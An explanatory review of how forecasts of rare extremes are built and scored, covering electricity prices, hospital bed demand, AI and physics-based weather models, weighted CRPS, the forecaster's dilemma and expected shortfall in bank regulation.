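In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) compared conformal correction with combining models. They forecast hourly day-ahead electricity prices in Great Britain for all of 2025, using only information available before each auction.

The combined forecast included a neural network, a quantile regression forest and a linear model based on past prices. The neural network was trained separately at each of 11 quantile levels with the pinball loss. The forest uses many decision trees to find similar past hours and takes all its quantiles from the prices in those hours. To weight the models at each level, the researchers ran a quantile regression of the actual price on the models' forecasts, and they updated the weights every week.

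| Forecast | Coverage of 90% interval, all hours | Coverage above £200 | Average width, £ | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.5% | 12% | 32.5 | 51.2 |
| Network with conformal correction | 90.0% | 19% | 34.1 | 51.7 |
| Forest | 91.7% | 71% | 36.6 | 47.8 |
| Combination | 90.0% | 65% | 32.8 | 44.1 |

The correction, recalculated daily from the previous 60 days, brought overall coverage to exactly 90%. It did little for price spikes because it moved the upper end of every interval by the same amount, whether or not a spike was likely. The combination gave the forest more weight in the tails and the network more weight in the middle, so the combined intervals were wider when a spike was likely but barely wider on average.

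Only 52 hours had prices above £200 per megawatt-hour, so those percentages are imprecise. Even an ideal forecast would cover fewer than 90% of these hours, because they were selected after their prices turned out high. The pinball loss at level 0.95 avoids this selection problem because it includes every hour. It fell from 1.39 for the network to 1.15 for the combination. Comparing the combination with the correction is still slightly uneven, because the combination uses two extra models while the correction adjusts only one. A forecaster could combine the models first and then correct the result.

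### Training on estimated quantiles

Pinball loss can give the wrong quantile if the training data are estimated quantiles. Suppose a researcher has 200 weeks of data from each of many similar hospitals. They calculate each hospital's 0.99 quantile, then use pinball loss at level 0.99 to train a model to predict these estimates. The model learns the 0.99 quantile of the estimates, which is higher than the quantile the researcher wants.

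Zhu and colleagues proved that the bias is approximately the standard error of the estimated quantile times z, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to level τ. Here the bias is 2.33 × 5.3, or about 12 beds, so the model would predict 159 instead of 146.5. The bias is zero at the median and makes estimates of quantiles below the median too low. Absolute or squared error avoids this problem when each estimate uses many observations.

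They tested this with language models that read a description and predict 99 quantiles. One dataset contained about 840,000 Airbnb listings, each with at least four observed prices. With pinball loss, the predicted quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 were off by 33% on average, compared with 27% with absolute error, and the 95% intervals were about 40 times as wide.

The pinball version had the better CRPS, improving on a simple baseline by 53%, compared with 47% for absolute error. Zhu and colleagues still recommend absolute error because they consider the pinball version's wide intervals impractical. By their formula, the absolute-error intervals are only about 4% of the median price, which is probably far too narrow if the quantiles are off by 27%. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the intervals contained the actual prices.

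The proof assumes that the description fully determines a listing's price distribution, but two flats with similar descriptions can have very different prices. Minimizing pinball loss widens the predicted quantiles to account for this, while minimizing absolute error gives the typical quantile among similar listings. A host who wants to know how much a listing's price usually varies over a month may prefer absolute error, but someone predicting an unknown price from a listing's description needs the wider distribution.

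Extra examples helped most when data were scarce. On a smaller set of about 58,000 Stack Overflow questions, the models predicted how long an answer would take. Showing a model eight similar questions with their own quantiles reduced its average error from 267% to 99%, and giving each quantile its own position in the input reduced it to 84%. Claude Sonnet 4, which received similar examples but no additional training, had an average error of 145% and tended to underestimate the upper quantiles.

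### Combining noise and parameter uncertainty

A fitted quantile leaves out uncertainty about the model, which belongs in the forecast. CLEAR, the method by Azizi and colleagues, weights chance variation and model uncertainty separately. It estimates model uncertainty by refitting the model to resampled data and measuring how much the predictions vary. In simulations, quantile regression alone covered too few outcomes where data were sparse, and CLEAR corrected this.

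Most of CLEAR's advantage in width over ordinary quantile regression seems to come from fitting the quantiles to the errors of a point forecast rather than to the outcomes. On the 17 real datasets, quantile regression with only this change produced intervals just 3% wider than CLEAR's, although its pinball loss was 9.4% higher.

The weights also changed sensibly with the data in a study of house prices in Ames, Iowa. With two predictors, model uncertainty was 0.03 times as large as chance variation. With all 80 predictors, it was nearly eight times as large, and with only a fifth of the training data, about 250 times. The last figure is unreliable because the relative weight had reached the highest value the researchers allowed. They also warn that CLEAR may overfit with fewer than about 150 calibration observations.

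### Train at one level or fit the whole distribution?

The next table compares the sample quantile with the quantile of a fitted normal distribution for the hospital's 200 weeks. The last column shows how far the normal quantile would be from the true one if demand were lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Level | Standard error, sample quantile | Standard error, fitted normal | Error if demand is lognormal |
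|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 | +1.9 |
| 0.90 | 2.4 | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| 0.95 | 3.0 | 2.2 | −2.9 |
| 0.99 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −8.9 |

If demand is normal, fitting a normal distribution gives an estimate of the 0.99 quantile with about half the standard error of the sample quantile. But if demand is lognormal, the estimate from the fitted normal is nearly nine beds too low, however much data the hospital collects. The sample quantile's standard error would be about eight beds with 200 weeks of lognormal data and under four with 1,000.

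For a bed planner who needs only the 0.9 quantile, training directly at that level is a good choice if the model has few coefficients, and it doesn't require assuming a shape for the distribution. With 200 independent weeks of data and a single number to estimate, estimation error raises the expected cost by less than 1%. Each extra coefficient adds a roughly similar amount, so with 20 coefficients the increase would be about 15%.

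Direct training also helps when a simple model can't fit the whole distribution well, because it fits the model best at the level that matters for the decision. But it doesn't guarantee the best tail forecast. In the electricity study, the directly trained network had a lower pinball loss than the forest at the median (3.94 against 4.19) but a higher one at level 0.95 (1.39 against 1.22). The forest's distribution included past price spikes, although it could never predict a price above the highest in its past year of data.

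He and Zhang also tested CAViaR, which models a quantile directly, and found its CRPS 10.6% worse than the baseline's. But the CRPS scores the whole distribution, so this result is weak evidence of how well CAViaR predicts the one quantile it is designed for.

Fitting the whole distribution is better when several users need different quantiles, or when the level is so high that few observations lie beyond it and the forecaster has good reason to trust the assumed shape. If the shape is doubtful, a generalised Pareto tail is safer than extending a normal curve that mostly reflects ordinary weeks. The hospital's 200 weeks of data are too few to determine the tail's shape at level 0.999, so the forecaster should report the estimates under several plausible shapes, which range from about 160 to 183 beds.

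## How can forecasts of rare extremes be checked?

The best check is a score that covers every forecast, whether or not an extreme followed, but gives extra weight to the range where extremes lie. Even with such a score, a few years of data are seldom enough to tell which of two forecasters is better.

### Counting exceedances

Suppose the hospital's forecaster reports a 0.99 quantile every week for three years. If the quantiles are correct, demand exceeds them in about 1.6 of the 156 weeks on average, and there is a 21% chance that it never does. Three years without an exceedance are therefore weak evidence that the forecasts were too high.

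The simplest test compares the number of exceedances with the number expected. If the quantiles are correct, the chance of five or more exceedances in three years is only 2%, so the hospital could reject the forecasts if it saw that many. But if demand exceeded the forecast quantiles in 2% of weeks, twice the intended rate, the hospital would still have only about a one in five chance of seeing five or more. It would need roughly 900 weeks, or 17 years, for an 80% chance of detecting the error at the 5% significance level. These figures assume independent weeks, so an epidemic forecaster would need even more data.

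A correct count doesn't guarantee a useful forecast either. A forecaster who reports 10,000 beds in 99 weeks out of 100 and zero in the remaining week has an exceedance rate of 1%. Scoring the forecasts with pinball loss would reveal the problem, because the loss depends on the size of each error.

The exceedance rate and pinball loss can also disagree about serious models. Lee (2026), in *A Markov duration model with power-law decay via level—slope matching*, forecast how long the prices of S&P 500 futures and Nvidia shares would take to move by a set amount, using three amounts for each asset, which gave six samples. In all six, Lee's new model, in which the effect of a burst of activity fades slowly, had the exceedance rate closest to 1% at level 0.99. Its rates averaged between 1.03% and 1.75%, while an older model, autoregressive conditional duration, had rates between 1.53% and 2.58%.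 But the new model's pinball loss at level 0.9 was higher than the older model's in every sample, by 0.7% to 11.8%.

That comparison mixes two quantile levels, so the losses at level 0.99 are more informative. The new model did clearly worse than the older one at that level in three samples and clearly better in one, with no clear difference in the other two. Even the smallest sample had hundreds of thousands of waiting times, so a shortage of data does not explain these results. A model can have nearly the right exceedance rate overall while setting its quantile too high at some times and too low at others.

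### The forecaster's dilemma

If we judge forecasters only on the disasters that happened, their best strategy is to always predict disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) introduces this problem with the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of warning before the earthquake. The scientists were later acquitted.

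The demonstration uses 10,000 simulated outcomes, whose mean changes from case to case. The perfect forecaster knows the current mean. Another forecaster reports the same long-run distribution every time. The "extremist" knows the current mean but adds 2.5 to it, which is 2.5 times the outcome's long-run standard deviation. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes |
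|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist has by far the worst score overall and the best score on the extremes.

Selecting cases by their outcome changes what the forecaster should report. In the hospital's normal forecast, mean demand is 100 patients, but the mean over weeks with more than 133 patients is 141. If the forecaster is scored by squared error in those weeks alone, they should report 141 every week, because the other 19 weeks out of 20 don't affect the score.

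The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcome much more predictable, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extremes too. They also found the problem in forecasts of US economic growth and inflation, which are hard to predict, from 1985 to 2011. Of four models, the one whose parameters and volatility could change over time did best over all quarters. But a simpler version with constant parameters did better on the roughly 10% of quarters with very weak growth or very high inflation. On the high-inflation quarters, all four models also appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is implausible.

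Selecting cases by the forecast can also let forecasters manipulate the comparison. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two systems only when at least one of them forecasts 20 mm of rain or more. If the second system's operators see the first system's forecast in advance, they can bring a case into the comparison by raising their own forecast to 20 mm whenever they expect that to score better than the first.

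### Weighting thresholds or quantiles

To avoid the dilemma, an evaluator can fix the weights in advance and then score every case. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was at or below z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) expresses how much the evaluator cares about threshold z. If w is 1 above 150 patients and 0 below, the score depends only on the forecast probabilities of demand exceeding each level from 150 upwards.

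The quantile-weighted CRPS puts the weights on quantile levels instead:

2 × ∫ v(τ) × (pinball loss at level τ) dτ.

If every weight is 1, both formulas give the ordinary CRPS.

Both scores are proper. For example, the expected squared difference at each threshold is smallest when the forecaster reports the true probability. The same is true of a weighted sum of these differences, provided the weights don't depend on the outcome.

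The threshold-weighted score also penalises false alarms. Suppose an honest forecaster reports the hospital's normal distribution, with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and an alarmist reports the same distribution with its mean raised to 150. If all the weight is above 150 and 170 patients arrive, the alarmist scores 9.7 and the honest forecaster 19.9, where lower is better. But in every week with 150 patients or fewer, the alarmist scores 2.3 and the honest forecaster almost zero. Demand exceeds 150 in only about one week in 160, so the alarmist does much worse on average. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a score weighted towards the highest 5% of outcomes also ranked the perfect forecaster first, with 0.018, ahead of the long-run distribution with 0.019 and the extremist with 0.575.

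Threshold weighting suits a hospital with 150 beds where the concern is overflow. In a quiet summer, when demand is about 60, any sensible forecast scores near zero. Quantile weighting evaluates the upper end of the forecast every week, whether that is 80 patients in July or 160 in January. For asylum applications, Zens and Bijak used a quantile-weighted score that sums the pinball loss over high quantile levels.

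In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) consider quantile weighting generally less useful than threshold weighting, because it emphasises part of the forecast distribution rather than particular outcomes. That is a good reason to prefer threshold weights for extreme heat warnings, but quantile weights are more useful to the bed planner, who relies on a high quantile every week.

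### Why the far tail remains hard to check

A proper score can't make up for missing data. If the threshold is the 0.999 quantile of weekly demand, there is an 86% chance that no week in three years exceeds it. If none does, the threshold-weighted score depends only on how much probability each forecaster gave to demand above the threshold. The forecaster with the lighter tail then scores better, even if the heavier tail was correct.

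Lerch and colleagues show this with samples of 100 observations from a distribution with a heavy upper tail. They compared a normal forecast with a better one, an equal mixture of the normal and the true distribution. As they raised the threshold, statistical tests based on the weighted scores identified the better forecast less and less often, and eventually almost never. Tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS increasingly favoured the normal forecast. When the data were normal, these tests seemed to become more powerful at high thresholds, but the same preference for lighter tails may explain this.

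Unweighted scores can be better than weighted ones at telling forecasts apart because they use all the data. If one of two forecasts is the true distribution, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the most powerful test adds up the difference in log scores over every observation. Ordinary weeks then provide evidence about which forecast is right, unless the two differ only in the far tail.

Even with plenty of data, the score may barely distinguish a good tail from a bad one. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, prove that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected weighted CRPS arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. For example, a forecast could match the true distribution up to a level that demand exceeds once in 10,000 weeks, and assign zero probability to anything higher. Its average score would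 be almost the same as the true distribution's, but it would badly mislead a planner preparing for the worst case.

### Scores for single-number forecasts of extremes

The weighted CRPS needs a whole distribution, but many forecasters report only one number. For such forecasts, Taggart shows how to split a consistent scoring function into consistent parts, each covering a different range of the outcome.

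To score a quantile forecast only on values above a threshold, a hospital can raise any lower forecast or outcome to the threshold and then calculate the pinball loss. With a threshold of 150 patients and τ = 0.9, a forecast of 140 followed by 160 patients has a loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9. A forecast of 160 followed by 140 patients has a loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. If both numbers are below 150, the loss is zero. When the true quantile is below 150, it scores no better than any other forecast up to 150, so the hospital should also check the ordinary pinball loss.

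For a forecast x of the mean, the corresponding part of the squared error is

(y − a)₊² − (x − a)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − a)₊,

where (·)₊ means that negative values count as zero. The same two errors now score 100 for the missed surge and 300 for the false alarm. A hospital that fears shortages should not use this version. It is designed for forecasts of the mean, and its penalties favour the opposite caution.

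Each part corresponds to the area under one stretch of a Murphy diagram, so it reflects only decisions with thresholds in that range. Taggart compares two simulated systems with nearly the same mean squared error, 4.14 and 4.02. The first system is much better for thresholds below 10, scoring 0.61 against 2.65, but the second is better above 10, scoring 1.36 against 3.53.

Two real systems for forecasting daily rainfall in Sydney also ranked differently at different quantiles. When the scoring emphasised days with more than about 40 mm of rain, one system had better day-ahead forecasts of the 0.9 quantile and the other had better forecasts of the 0.25 quantile. A user worried about flooding and a user worried about cancelling an event unnecessarily could therefore prefer different systems.

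### AI and physics-based weather models

Studies of whether AI weather models can predict extremes have reached conflicting conclusions. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of score can explain much of the conflict. It compares three AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The test covered land areas in 2022 and forecasts one to ten days ahead. A value counted as extreme if it went beyond the local 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. The table shows the results for heat.

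| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES was generally best when the researchers calculated squared error only for records that occurred, because that calculation ignores false alarms. With Taggart's score for the mean, HRES was much worse than all the AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. False alarms accounted for 86% of the HRES score for heat but only 19% of Aurora's.

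The counts in the table give a rough way to choose between the models, which neither ranking does. For every 100 heat records, HRES predicts about 26 more than Aurora but raises about 88 more false alarms. Someone who acts directly on the forecasts should prefer HRES if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, and Aurora otherwise.

Users can also learn to correct a model that consistently forecasts too few extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons* accounts for this by using what happened after similar forecasts to convert each single forecast into a distribution, then calculating the threshold-weighted CRPS. On data for 2020, GraphCast beat HRES after this correction for every weather variable, type of monthly record and lead time. For values above the 99th percentile, the AI model FuXi was best in 28% of combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast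 in 26% and HRES in 19%. The correction used the same data as the test, so these results measure how much information the forecasts contain, not how accurate they would have been in use. In the 2022 comparison, HRES scored better under the same method at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones.

Other AI models produce ensembles, sets of simulated forecasts that give probabilities directly. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, again on land in 2022. The table shows how much lower the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS was for temperature. "Far beyond" means at two standard deviations past the old monthly record, where the standard deviation measures how much the month's extreme varies from year to year.

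| Threshold | Two days ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, at the old record | 18–34% | 2–10% |
| Heat, far beyond it | 55–62% | 26–46% |
| Cold, at the old record | 34–41% | 9–17% |

For wind records two days ahead, three of the four AI ensembles scored 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble, while the fourth, a small model called GenCast-mini, scored 29% worse.

The large gains for heat far beyond the record are uncertain, because temperatures passed that threshold in only 28 combinations of place and time, some of which may belong to the same heatwave. Two days ahead, the physics-based ensemble gave such heat a probability about eight times its actual frequency, so the AI ensembles gained mostly in cases where the extreme heat did not occur. One of them, WeatherNext 2, had a 61% better weighted score but an 18% worse ordinary CRPS on the 28 actual cases. The second figure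 is subject to the forecaster's dilemma, so it doesn't show that WeatherNext 2 was the worse forecaster, but there is little evidence about its performance in record heat.

The results also depended on which estimate of the actual weather the researchers used. The table uses ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that all four AI models were trained on. Scored against ECMWF's operational analysis instead, three of the four AI ensembles were generally worse than the physics-based one at the old heat record, though most still did better at temperatures far above it.

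For heavy rain, the result also depends on the size of the area over which forecasts are compared with observations. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) used rain gauges to compare GraphCast with HRRR, a US physics-based model with a 3 km grid, over 32 months and for forecasts up to 48 hours ahead. If a detailed model puts a storm in slightly the wrong place, a gauge-by-gauge comparison penalises it twice, for the rain it missed and for the rain it wrongly predicted. This affects GraphCast's smoother forecasts less.

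When forecasts were compared with individual gauges, GraphCast scored better than HRRR for rain above the 99th percentile at every lead time. Loveday and Hertneky then treated all the forecast values in the area around each gauge as equally likely, using areas of about 21 by 27 km and 63 by 81 km. With this method, HRRR had the better ordinary CRPS at every lead time, but was better for extreme rain only at short lead times. Above the 99.9th percentile, HRRR's advantage was statistically significant only six hours ahead and with the larger area.

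### Why expected shortfall has no score of its own

Expected shortfall, the average outcome in the worst share 1 − τ of cases, is harder to score than a quantile. Gneiting proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that no score for expected shortfall alone can make the correct answer the unique best report for every distribution.

Two forecast distributions for the hospital illustrate the reason, with expected shortfall taken at level 0.9. In the first, there are certain to be 200 patients, so the expected shortfall is 200. In the second, there are 100 patients with probability 0.95 and 300 with probability 0.05. Half of the worst 10% of cases have 300 patients and half have 100, so the expected shortfall is again 200.

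Suppose a score made 200 the best report under both distributions. If a coin toss decided which distribution applied, the expected score of any report would be the average of its expected scores under the two, so 200 would still score best. But the correct expected shortfall would be 225, because the worst 10% would consist of 300 patients with probability 0.025 and 200 with probability 0.075.

In 2016, Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed that the problem disappears if the forecaster reports the quantile and the expected shortfall together. For positive outcomes, one suitable score for a reported quantile v and expected shortfall e is

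ln(e) + [v + max(y − v, 0)/(1 − τ)]/e.

The expression in square brackets is the earlier formula for expected shortfall, so its expected value is lowest when v is the τ-quantile. Once v is correct, the expected value of the whole score is lowest when e is the expected shortfall.

In the hospital's 25 scenarios, the correct forecast at level 0.9 is a quantile of 120 and an expected shortfall of 204, which gives an expected score of 6.32. Reporting an expected shortfall of 150 instead raises the score to 6.37, and reporting a quantile of 90 instead raises it to 6.64. Many other joint scores are also consistent, and they can rank imperfect forecasts differently.

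### From value-at-risk to expected shortfall in banking

Since 1996, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they need against trading losses. The original measure was value-at-risk at 99%, which is the 0.99 quantile of losses. A bank could take positions with rare but enormous losses without raising this number, so in 2016 the Committee replaced it with expected shortfall at 97.5%. For normally distributed losses the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, but heavy tails usually make the expected shortfall higher.

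A supervisor can test a single model's forecasts of expected shortfall without a consistent score, for instance by comparing the average loss on exceedance days with the forecast. Some critics were therefore wrong to conclude from Gneiting's result that supervisors could not check such forecasts at all. To rank two models, a supervisor does need a consistent score, and can use the joint score.

The Basel rules still check banks' models by counting exceedances of value-at-risk. A correct 99% value-at-risk has an average of 2.5 exceedances over 250 trading days, and the bank's capital requirement starts to rise at five. A correct model reaches five in 11% of years, while a model with twice the proper exceedance rate stays below five in 44%.

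Counting how often losses exceed the forecast quantile can't catch a bank that forecasts the quantile correctly but underestimates the losses beyond it. Expected shortfall was adopted mainly to capture those losses. A joint score, which evaluates the quantile and expected shortfall forecasts together, could reveal the error. Lerch and colleagues note that Fissler and co-authors have raised the option of using such a score to test a bank's model against a competing one. But losses exceed a correct 97.5% quantile on only about six days a year, so supervisors would need many years of data to tell two similar models apart.
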